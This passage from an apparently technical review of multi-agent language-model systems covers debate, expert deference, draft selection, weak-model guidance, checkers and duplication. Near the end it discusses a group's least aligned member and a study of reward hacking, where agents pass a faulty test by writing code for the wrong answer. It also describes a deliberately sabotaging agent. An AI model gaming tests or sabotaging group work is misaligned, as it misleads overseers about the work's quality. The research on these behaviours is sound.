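which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, this threshold is 0.75. A model with an accuracy of 0.6 gains 6 points from the round, while a model with an accuracy of 0.9 loses 6, even though both are three times as likely to correct a given mistake as to abandon a given right answer. Debate can therefore improve a weak member and make a strong one worse at the same time.

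The formula assumes that a and b stay the same no matter how many of the other members are right. Adding a weaker model would probably lower a and raise b for the other members, so a designer has to measure both rates with that model in the group.

Debate can also appear useful because it gives the group more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a group of five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time after debate, and a vote on five separate answers without debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also answer several times.

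### Discussions in which the group knows its expert

A group could avoid some of this damage by following its best member, if it knows which one that is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups do this in free discussion. Each group had four agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, all on GPT-4o-mini, or two on each. The agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

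The three problems came from research on human teams. In two of them, the group ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. In some runs, they also told the whole group who the expert was, used its ranking as a starting point, and warned against compromise.

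The next table shows ranking errors. An item that should be first but comes third adds 2 to the error, so lower numbers are better.

| Problem | Expert alone | Group, expert not named | Group, expert named | Group of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert helped noticeably only in the student election, and even there the group did much worse than the expert alone. Four agents that all had the expert's information did about as well as one such agent, so discussion itself was not the problem. The loss appeared when three of the four lacked that information. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human groups generally matched their expert once they knew who it was.

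The transcripts suggest that groups fell short partly because agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring to it. In one discussion of the Moon problem, the expert declined to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but still proposed 8th place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had a language model label instances of compromise and deference in 30 discussions of each problem, and two people agreed with 94 per cent of the labels they checked. Groups that compromised more did worse on the Moon and election problems (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the shortfall), while groups that deferred more did better. The yacht problem showed the same tendency, but not reliably.

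Simple averaging shows why this habit does more damage in a large group. Suppose the expert correctly puts an item 12th and everyone else puts it 4th. The average is 8th in a group of two, 6th in a group of four and 5th in a group of eight. Pappu and colleagues found that the shortfall grew on all three problems as groups went from two to four to eight agents.

Stronger instructions narrowed the gap between the group and its expert but didn't close it. An automatic prompt search on the Moon problem ended with an instruction to copy the expert's ranking exactly unless agents could justify a change. The group's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, while the expert alone had an error of 13.6. If a designer already knows which agent is the expert and wants the others to copy its answer, using that answer directly is simpler.

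The same habit may protect a group against a hostile member. In a separate experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. The group's ranking became only slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the group diluted the saboteur's view just as it diluted the expert's, which fits the averaging example. But each condition had only three runs, and the saboteur argued for an extreme position. An agent that proposed small, plausible changes might have had more influence.

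Pappu and colleagues also tested groups of four different models on 100 questions from each of five tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Groups that were not told which model was the expert scored below their best member on every test, by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The largest loss was on MATH-500, a mathematics test, where GPT-4o-mini scored 73.5 per cent alone, but a group made up of GPT-4o-mini and three weaker models scored 63 per cent.

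Groups that were told which member was the expert beat their best member on four of the five tests. However, the researchers chose the expert for each question by looking at which model had done best on it, which nobody could do in ordinary use without already having the answers. The paper's abstract gives a loss of up to 41.1 per cent "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but in the results that figure is for groups that were not told. It measures how far they fell short of an ideal group that picks a right answer whenever any member has one. By the same measure, groups that were told lost between 3.7 and 24.2 per cent.

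### Merging drafts or selecting one

Studies seem to disagree about whether different models work better together than copies of one model. In the Mixture-of-Agents method, introduced in 2024, several different models write drafts and another model merges them. Its developers reported better results than any single model achieved. A 2025 study tested Self-MoA, in which one strong model writes all the drafts, and found that it consistently beat the mixed version.

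Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, propose that whether a weaker model helps a group depends on how well the last step picks out the best draft. Merging drafts may keep the weak parts of each, while a good selector can ignore a bad draft. They tested this on 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, summaries, ethics and creative writing. In the selecting groups, a panel of three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2) chose the best of three drafts. The panel then compared each group's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the panel judged the two equally good.

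| Models that wrote drafts | Last step | Win rate, same judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Panel selects | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel selects | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Panel selects | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Drafters vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet merges | 0.179 | 0.312 |

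Different models helped only when the panel selected a draft. The fourth column is the fairer test because in the third the panel was judging answers it had chosen itself. The two independent judges gave almost the same ranking, but the lead over Opus alone shrank by about half for the group with Haiku and by almost two thirds for the group with GPT-5.4.

Surprisingly, the group in the first row, which included the weaker model Claude Haiku, did better than the group of three strong models and cost 60 per cent less. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak draft makes the best one easier to recognise. But Haiku replaced GPT-5.4 instead of joining the group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding Haiku from the effect of removing GPT-5.4. They had not planned this comparison and describe it as exploratory. They also compared every group only with Opus working alone. If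 the judges preferred Gemini's writing, for example, using Gemini for every task might have worked just as well.

The test may also understate how well merging works. Claude Sonnet wrote the merged answers, but they were compared with an answer from Claude Opus, which is generally more capable, so part of the loss may come from using a weaker writer. The test also used only one round of merging, whereas Mixture-of-Agents can use several. Maryanskyy and colleagues think several rounds could explain why the original method succeeded, but they didn't test them.

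### How good the selector has to be

The idea leads to a threshold for the selector's skill. Let M be the average quality of a group's drafts, O the average quality of the best draft for each task, and B the quality of the best model working alone. A selector that chooses at random gets M, and a perfect one gets O. Let s be the share of that distance that a real selector covers, so that the group's result is

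Q = M + s(O − M).

The group does better than its best model alone when Q is greater than B. Rearranging gives

s > (B − M)/(O − M).

The right-hand side is the threshold. A weaker member lowers M, which raises the threshold. If that member sometimes writes the best draft, it can also raise O, which lowers the threshold.

Suppose three models are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. M is 0.70, O is 0.984 and B is 0.90, so a selector has to cover 70 per cent of the distance from M to O to match B. A majority vote covers only 32 per cent, which is why this group's vote was less accurate than its best member in the earlier calculation.

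Pappu and colleagues' five tests provide enough data to calculate the threshold for real groups. The last three columns show the share needed to match the best member, then the shares that a plain vote and a free discussion achieved when nobody named the expert.

| Test | Average member | Best member | At least one right | Share needed | Vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 77.3% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
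| GPQA Diamond | 67.3% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 52.0% | 62.3% | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.6% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Discussion beat voting on all five tests, whereas most of the debates between small models did not beat voting. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, discussion scored 28 per cent and voting scored 14. On four tests, discussion fell 0.5 to 2 points short of the threshold, which could be chance with only 100 questions. On MATH-500, it covered about half the share it needed. The weaker members lowered the average there a great deal but raised the ceiling by only 5.5 points, because they rarely solved a problem that GPT-4o-mini could not.

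A similar calculation shows what happens when one more model joins. If the selector's share s stays the same, the group's result changes by

s × (change in O) + (1 − s) × (change in M).

If a model that is right 60 per cent of the time joins two that are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, O rises from 0.990 to 0.996 and M falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Adding the weaker model then helps only if s is above 0.94. On a harder task, the two stronger models might each be right 60 per cent of the time and the weaker one 40 per cent. O then rises from 0.84 to 0.904 and M falls from 0.60 to 0.533, so adding the weaker model helps if s is above 0.51. A weaker model is therefore more likely to be worth adding on tasks where the stronger ones often fail.

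The assumption that s stays the same doesn't always hold. Adding a third voter to a majority vote, for instance, raises s, which is why a voter at 0.6 slightly improved a pair at 0.9 in the earlier calculation. With a separate selector, the designer has to measure s before and after adding the weaker model.

### When a strong model should work alone

If the strongest model already does a task well, even a good group may add little. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations. They used nine models, from GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six tests covered web research, finance, planning, office work, programming and terminal commands. Most groups consisted of copies of one model, so the results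 mainly concern whether to form a group at all.

On the finance test, a single agent scored 35 per cent on average and a group with a coordinator scored 63 per cent. The agents in the group could research company filings, news and operations separately and then combine their findings. On the planning test, which used the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 57 per cent and every kind of group scored lower, between 17 and 35 per cent. Each step depended on the one before, so agents in a group used much of their budget passing on information that one agent could have looked up itself.

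Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to all the results to predict when more agents help. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b,

where b is the single agent's score in standard units. This reaches zero at a b of 0.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 45 per cent. Above that, the formula predicts that adding agents lowers the score. The rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 further comparisons, each with 20 tasks.

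Kim and colleagues describe the 45 per cent threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal law, and the exact figure is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and the second is no longer statistically reliable once the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same test. Some average scores are also exceptions to the rule. On the office test, a single agent scored 63 per cent and a debating group scored 66 per cent. On the terminal test, a single agent scored 34 per cent and a group with a coordinator scored 28 per cent.

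The 45 per cent rule did not help in a later test on simulated customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared single agents with groups of three copies of the same model in about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, shopping and telephone service. The models were small GPT-5 models, two Gemini 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models. The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and equally well in the other. In two comparisons where the rule predicted a gain, the group scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

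The group's design may explain part of this result. Its planning agent never saw descriptions of the tools another agent used, and that other agent carried out only about a quarter of the planned database changes exactly as ordered. Without the spending limit, the group at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times the typical number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Yang and Shi therefore recommend a single agent as the default for this design.

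Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Qwen3.5 models are newer, but stronger models have since appeared. A weaker partner will do newer models less harm if they are better at recognising bad arguments, and will have less to correct if they make fewer mistakes. A designer therefore can't use the percentages above to predict results for a current model, but can repeat the comparisons with that model.

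### Checks before adding a weaker model

A designer can test a candidate on a few hundred tasks with known answers, similar to those the group will do:

1. Give the best member the same budget alone. If three models answer once and then revise after reading each other's answers, they use about as many tokens as nine separate answers, when answers are as long as the question. The fair comparison is therefore with the best member answering nine times and taking a vote.
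2. Look for tasks that only the candidate gets right. If there are none, even a perfect selector can't benefit from its answers. The candidate may still be useful if it has information that the others lack, such as access to a separate database.
3. Record the other members' answers before and after they read the candidate's. If they abandon more right answers than they correct wrong ones, the group should count the candidate's vote without showing its reasoning to the others, or leave it out.
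4. Test the selector with the candidate's drafts included. It should cover a larger share of the distance between the average and the best draft than the threshold requires. For open-ended work, the judges that score the final answers should not be the ones that selected them.
5. Try the candidate in different roles. In Kim and colleagues' web research test, a weaker Claude model that coordinated stronger ones scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 when every agent was strong. The OpenAI and Google models showed no such gain, but with all three companies it was better to have the strong models do the research than coordinate it.
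6. Compare the group with and without the candidate on the same tasks, and count only those where the result changes. If the candidate rescues 14 tasks out of 200 and spoils 6, the group gains 4 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 per cent of the time, so the designer should test more tasks before deciding.

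## Compensating for a weak language model in a pipeline

A pipeline's designer may have to keep a weak model because it is cheap or because another organisation chose it. The designer can still improve the result without changing the model, for example by giving it a better starting point, clearer instructions or more attempts.

### Letting the stronger model go first

The first agent in a pipeline usually settles conventions that later agents depend on, such as units and file names. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on a task in which agents had to work out such conventions themselves. Two agents each received a map of the same six-by-six maze, with about half the cells hidden. They had to agree on every move before it counted and reach the goal within 50 messages. Nobody told them how to describe positions or who should lead.

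The score for each attempt was

(a − b)/a,

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that reached the goal scored 1, and a pair that ended further away than it started scored below 0.

Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than they did alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve the mazes by itself, but two copies of it scored only 0.39, while two copies of the stronger model o3 scored 0.88. The table gives the results when Davidson and colleagues mixed models.

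| Stronger model, weaker model | Stronger starts | Weaker starts | Two copies of stronger | Two copies of weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Grok-3, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

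o3 and GPT-4.1-mini did better when o3 sent the first message, and the opening messages suggest why. o3 began by defining a coordinate system, giving its starting position and asking for the cells it could not see. GPT-4.1-mini explained the map's symbols but did not propose a way to refer to positions. Without one, an agent may read (1,2) as row 1, column 2 while its partner reads it as column 1, row 2. Two copies of Grok-3 made this mistake and did not notice at first, because the start and the goal had the same coordinates either way.

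When GPT-4.1-mini started, o3 partly copied its style. o3 still proposed coordinates, but it looked for the next good move and no longer tried to piece together the whole map. Across 53 pairs of models, those that shared and merged their maps more scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). Attempts in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, against 0.47 for the rest. These are correlations, and stronger models also planned ahead more often, so sharing a map may explain only part of the difference.

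Davidson and colleagues used the advantage of a strong start to design a method called relay inference. A strong model and a weak one exchange the first few messages, and then a second copy of the weak model takes over for the strong one. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 could see only half the maze when it wrote that message, so it could not have given away the solution.

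Relay inference is cheap because the strong model writes few of the messages. Suppose a conversation takes 20 messages, and each message costs 1 unit from the weak model or 10 from the strong one. Two weak models then cost 20 units, a mixed pair that splits the messages evenly costs 110, and relay inference with one strong message costs 29.

In another test, two copies of the weak model began the conversation, and o3 replaced one of them after two, four, six or eight messages. The later o3 joined, the less it improved the result, probably because it again copied the style of the conversation. This suggests using the strong model in a pipeline to write the specification rather than to repair a finished draft.

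Some mixed pairs scored lower than either model did when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.28 or 0.32 together, depending on which started, while two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36. The clearest case is in the last row of the table, where GPT-4.1-mini started and Grok-3 followed. A designer therefore cannot assume that a mixed pair will score at least as well as two copies of its weaker member.

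The strongest model was not always the best one to start. Gemini 2.5 Pro's short messages worked well with its own copy but less well with Flash-Lite, which did better with the weaker but wordier Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may need less help, since two copies of GPT-5 already scored 0.99. The agents in the maze could also ask each other questions, which an agent in a one-way pipeline cannot do. Clear conventions may therefore matter even more in a pipeline, but these experiments did not test that.

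### Adapting instructions to the weaker model

A good plan from a strong model helps only if the weak model can follow it. Wang and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong models and the very small Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B as the weak ones. One agent wrote an outline or plan and the other carried it out. The tasks were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 short programming problems and 20 delivery routes, scored by how close they came to the best route.

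| Guide and solver | Mathematics | Programming | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 79.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Both weak | 52.0% | 40.0% | 69.3% |
| Strong guide, weak solver | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |

The weak solvers did no better with a strong guide than with a copy of themselves. Across 12 combinations of guide, solver and task, the strong guide helped in one, made no difference in another and did harm in ten. The individual differences could be chance because there were so few problems, and the 12 results are not independent because they share problems and solvers. But a large benefit from strong guides should still have been visible.

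Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a rectangle that is 8 centimetres long and whose width is 3 centimetres less than its length. A strong guide set out the correct steps, but the weak solver gave the area as 25 square centimetres instead of 40, as if both sides were 5 centimetres.

Their remedy adjusts the guidance to how confused the weak model's last reply appears. It starts from entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable something is:

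H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the reply made up by word i. A reply that repeats one word has an entropy of 0, and one that uses four words equally often has an entropy of 2. Wang and colleagues add points for hedging words such as "maybe" and for poor structure, and subtract points for coherent reasoning and relevance to the problem. A high total is supposed to mean that the weak model has not understood.

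The strong model then chooses one of three levels of help:

- If the total is 2.0 or less, it checks the reply and makes small corrections.
- If the total is between 2.0 and 3.5, it explains what is wrong and outlines an approach.
- If the total is above 3.5, it breaks the problem into small steps and gives examples.

In one example, the weak model's first reply scores 4.2, so it receives detailed steps. Its next reply scores 1.8 and gets only a quick check. Both limits fall by 0.2 after each round, up to 0.6 overall. Wang and colleagues intend this to reduce help as the weak model improves, but it does the opposite for any given reply. A score of 1.9 would bring light help in the first round and moderate help in the second.

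The system can also save the problems it solves, with their steps, and show the weak model the three most similar ones when a new problem arrives. The next table gives average scores for the four pairs of strong and weak models.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 51.0% | 43.5% | 66.6% |
| Adapted guidance | 64.0% | 43.5% | 71.6% |
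| Adapted guidance and saved examples | 69.0% | 46.0% | 81.3% |

The gain in mathematics was large, with one pair, Claude and Llama, rising from 38 to 78 per cent. In programming, until the system added saved examples, adapted guidance was no better than telling the model to reason step by step. Even with those examples, the weak solvers remained 10 points below the strong pairs in mathematics and 33 points below in programming.

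The cause of the gains is less clear. Wang and colleagues describe the baseline as a weak agent working alone, but its scores are identical to those of the weak solvers with ordinary strong guides, so the gains may be relative to unsuitable help rather than no help. The strong model also checked every reply and let the weak model retry wrong ones, so some of the improvement probably comes from extra attempts. A comparison with the same number of attempts and a fixed level of help would show how much the entropy score adds.

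The benefit of saved examples is also uncertain for the routes. GPT-4o and Qwen scored 14.1 points higher with them, although the system looked up examples only 3.3 per cent of the time. With just 20 routes, chance may explain much of that gain.

The score also measures how a reply reads, which may have little to do with whether it is right. A short, confident mistake can get a low score, while a long, careful answer can get a high one because it uses many different words. The method therefore still depends on a strong model that can recognise a wrong answer, and that model could often solve the problem itself. Adapted guidance makes most sense when the weak model has to do the work, for instance because only it is allowed to access a client's files.

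### Giving the weak stage more attempts

Extra attempts need no strong guide, but the designer has to decide which stage should get them. The method of Bian and colleagues, called WORC, predicts this from the kind of task. They tested it on a pipeline of four agents that gather relevant facts, restate the problem, work out the steps and write the solution. WORC ranks the agents as follows:

1. For each kind of task, a search program tries different sets of weights for the four agents on ten sample problems. A language model scores each agent's output, and agents with better output receive higher weights. The weights always add up to 1.
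2. The system stores the best weights with a numerical description of the task. This covers the meaning of the sample problems, their length, how many names they contain and how many arithmetic or logical symbols they use.
3. When a new kind of task arrives, a small neural network predicts the weights from the same kind of description. WORC treats the agent with the lowest weight as the weakest.

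It then divides B extra attempts among the agents. Agent i, with weight wᵢ, receives

mᵢ = B × exp(τ(1 − wᵢ)) / Σ exp(τ(1 − wⱼ)),

rounded to a whole number, where the sum covers all the agents. The value of τ sets how strongly the formula favours weak agents. Suppose the weights are 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, and there are eight extra attempts to share.

| τ | Agent at 0.35 | Agent at 0.30 | Agent at 0.25 | Agent at 0.10 |
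|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

When τ is 1, the differences in weight are too small to matter after rounding. When τ is 10, the weakest agent receives three quarters of the attempts, which is wasteful if the ranking is wrong. After each stage makes its attempts, a language model selects the best result and passes it on.

Bian and colleagues compared four ways of using this pipeline on six tests of mathematics, logic, general knowledge and reading.

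| Extra attempts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| One for every agent | 80.0% |
| Two for each of the two weakest agents | 80.9% |
| Divided by the WORC formula | 82.2% |

WORC raised the average by 4.8 points, but giving every agent one extra attempt had already raised it by 2.6, so about half the gain came from retrying. The second and third rows both use four extra attempts, and concentrating them on the two weakest agents added another 0.9 points. The last 1.3 points can be attributed to the formula only if it also divided four extra attempts among the agents.

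Tests on three other multi-agent systems had similar results. WORC raised their scores by 3.0 to 4.0 points on three of the tests, while ordinary majority voting raised them by 1.4 to 1.7. In a separate cost comparison, WORC made the four-agent pipeline 80 per cent more expensive and raised its average score by only 2.0 points, from a higher starting score of 79.7.

All four agents in the main test ran on GPT-4o with different instructions, so the weakest agent was the one whose role GPT-4o performed worst. The results therefore do not show how well WORC would compensate for a weaker model. Extra attempts would achieve little if such a model failed the same tasks every time.

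An agent's weight can also be low because the task needs little from it. A fact-gathering agent, for example, may contribute little to a mathematics problem that already states every necessary fact. In that case, more attempts at gathering facts will not help. Before using the formula, a designer could replace the agent's output with a perfect one on a few problems and see whether the final answers improve.

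### Checking between stages

Checking after each stage can save much of the work that an undetected error would waste. Suppose a weak model has to do ten steps and gets each right 80 per cent of the time, independently. It gets all ten right only 11 per cent of the time. If a perfect checker tests only the finished job, the model needs about 9.3 full attempts on average, or 93 steps. If the checker tests each step and the model repeats only the failed ones, the average is 12.5 steps.

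*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a checker that has learned to judge single steps can make a weak model usually right, as long as the model has some chance of continuing correctly from any correct beginning. The difficulty in practice is finding a good enough checker, particularly if it is weaker than the agent it checks.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had six smaller or older models review code changes written mostly by GPT-5.4. Of 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, 101 were defective, usually because something was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to make a function reject every value other than true and false. Its change looked right and came with a test, but the function still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

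A reviewer can easily overlook something that is missing. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, accepted all nine incomplete changes in a trial set when it saw only the changed code. Giving reviewers an organised list of requirements and possible omissions made them more likely to reject any change, good or bad. With such a list, GPT-4.1 caught 91 per cent of the defects but also rejected 86 per cent of the good changes.

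The reviewers did much better when they also saw the results of the project's official tests. With those results, GPT-4.1 and another model judged all 122 changes in the main evaluation correctly. But official tests for a new change rarely exist in advance, and when they do, the group has little need for a reviewer.

Guo and colleagues therefore built a version that writes its own tests. It keeps only tests that fail on the old program, since this shows that they detect the missing behaviour. It also runs automatic checks for errors introduced by the change, and sends cases that these checks do not settle to a reviewer. On the changes by GPT-5.4, this system caught 76 per cent of the defects but rejected 66 per cent of the good changes, and it did about equally well on changes by a Gemini model. By the retry formula given earlier, a checker with these rates would raise a stage's success rate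 from 80 per cent to at most 81.6 per cent, while sending back 68 per cent of its jobs.

Larger reviewers were not consistently better. Working from the organised lists, Llama-3.1-8B caught 70 per cent of defects and the larger Qwen3-235B caught 28 per cent. Even strong recent models are poor at judging code by reading it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53 per cent of the time. A designer who wants better checks should therefore look first for a test the checker can run, and only then for a stronger checker.

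Even when no such test exists, a weak checker can question a stronger model about its reasons. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered difficult science questions and supported each answer with three to five separate claims. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the claim it found least convincing, then accepted the answer, rejected it or asked again. It accepted 77 per cent of the answers unchanged, and 84.2 per cent of these were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 percentage points lower. A pipeline could pass on the accepted answers and send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

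Checking answers this way works only in subjects where the checker is competent. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, Sedoc and colleagues found that with weaker pairs of models, accepted answers could be no more accurate than rejected ones, or even less so. A designer would not see this from the verdicts alone, and so needs to test the checker on questions from the same subject with known answers.

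A checker does not have to be able to do the job itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems criticised the answers of a stronger model that solved 71.7 per cent. The stronger model then revised its answers and solved 75.0 per cent. The gain is encouraging, but it is only about two problems out of 60 and could be chance.

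Advice from a weak critic can also do harm. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that an untrained critic of a coding agent gave nearly the same advice, to run the test script, in 330 of its 354 interventions. This sometimes interrupted agents that would have corrected themselves. Agents were also likely to copy a specific command suggested by a critic, so a bad one could go straight into their work. Small critics did better when trained to give only general guidance, whereas the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did better with detailed advice. Another safeguard, used in *Opera* (2026), is to filter the critic's comments before the agent sees them. Weaker critics relied on this filter more than stronger ones did.

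### Duplicating slow tasks

A slow stage can also hold up a pipeline. Engineers who run large groups of computers often deal with this by duplicating work. If one machine has not finished its task when most of the others have, the system gives the same task to another machine and uses whichever result arrives first. Mieczkowski and colleagues point to this method as a model for teams of language-model agents, but did not test it on them.

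Suppose five agents work at the same time and the next stage needs all five results. Each agent usually takes one minute but takes ten minutes one time in ten, perhaps because of a delay at the company that runs the model. At least one agent is slow 41 per cent of the time, so the next stage waits 4.7 minutes on average. If the system duplicates any task that is unfinished after two minutes, the average wait falls to 2.2 minutes, and the system starts only about 10 per cent more tasks.

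This calculation assumes that the delays are random. If a task is long, a copy of it will take just as long. If one agent is always slow, the copy has to go to a different agent, and giving the slow one less work from the start would be better. Comparing the times of several agents on the same task shows which explanation is right.

Delays matter most when later work depends on the slow task. When Mieczkowski and colleagues fixed each agent's share of the work in advance, the slowest agent typically finished 1.73 seconds behind the average on tasks with mostly independent parts. The gap was 3.91 seconds when half the parts formed a chain. Agents that chose their own work had smaller gaps, but their teams failed a median of 19 tests while working, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed shares. A system that duplicates only late tasks could keep the fixed shares and avoid most of these failures.

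The two copies must not interfere with each other, so each should write to its own file, and the system should discard the later result. Actions such as sending a payment should not be duplicated at all. A careless agent may finish first because it skipped a check, so the system should test the first result before it cancels the other copy.

### Faults that compensation can hide

Compensation can work so well that nobody notices a weak agent getting worse. Suppose a reliable test follows the agent's stage, and the agent may try up to five times. The table shows what happens as the agent's success rate falls, assuming independent attempts.

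| Success on one attempt | Success within five attempts | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 1.2 |
| 65% | 99.5% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 96.9% | 1.9 |
| 35% | 88.4% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 67.2% | 3.4 |

When the agent's success rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the stage's success rate falls by only 3 points, which an operator could easily miss. A further fall of 30 points in the agent's rate lowers the stage's rate by 30 points. The number of attempts shows the problem earlier, because it has already risen by more than half by the time the agent's rate reaches 50 per cent. A designer should therefore record how often each agent succeeds at the first attempt, as well as how often the whole stage succeeds.

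A fault that the test misses is more dangerous, because later agents build on it. Cuadron and Gupta measured this with 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, taken from the histories of 140 real projects. The same model handled every request in a chain, but each request began a new conversation and used the code left by the previous one. On average, the ten models completed 95 per cent of requests given on their own, but only 51 per cent of the chains.

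Undetected mistakes caused most of the difference. The agents declared a request finished when their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed an error, and the next request then failed about twice as often. For Claude Opus 5, the damage grew with the number of earlier failures:

| Earlier requests that had failed | Next request succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% |
| 1 | 92.2% |
| 2 | 86.0% |
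| 3 or more | 61.1% |

Difficult projects would produce a similar pattern, because they cause more failures both early and late. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code, the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Agents did almost as well building on their own code if it had passed an outside check. Without that check, they seldom fixed their mistakes later, and only 14 to 33 per cent of failed tests ever passed again.

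In a further experiment, after each request that failed an outside check, the agent learned only that its work was wrong and had one chance to repair it. This raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 per cent, though agents repaired only between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. They repaired between a quarter and a half when they were also told which test had failed.

The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a change broke something that had worked before, by 3 to 9 points. After a repair, a pipeline should therefore rerun the tests for all the earlier stages, as well as the one that failed.

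## Guarding against the least aligned member

A group can be safer than its least aligned member, equally safe or less safe, depending on whether one member can do harm alone and whether members change each other's behaviour. Suppose four agents each misuse their access on 0.1 per cent of jobs, and a fifth does so on 5 per cent. If any of them can do harm alone and they act independently, the group does harm on 5.4 per cent of jobs. Making the other four perfect would lower this only to 5 per cent. If the fifth agent instead needs another agent's approval for every action, and the approver allows one harmful request in 1,000, the fifth agent's misuse does harm on only 0.005 per cent of jobs.

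Both results assume that agents behave the same in a group as alone. Experiments with language-model agents show that many do not, and that a group can be less safe than any of its members alone.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how it spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade code that singled out particular tests. Agents could honestly submit a correct program that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

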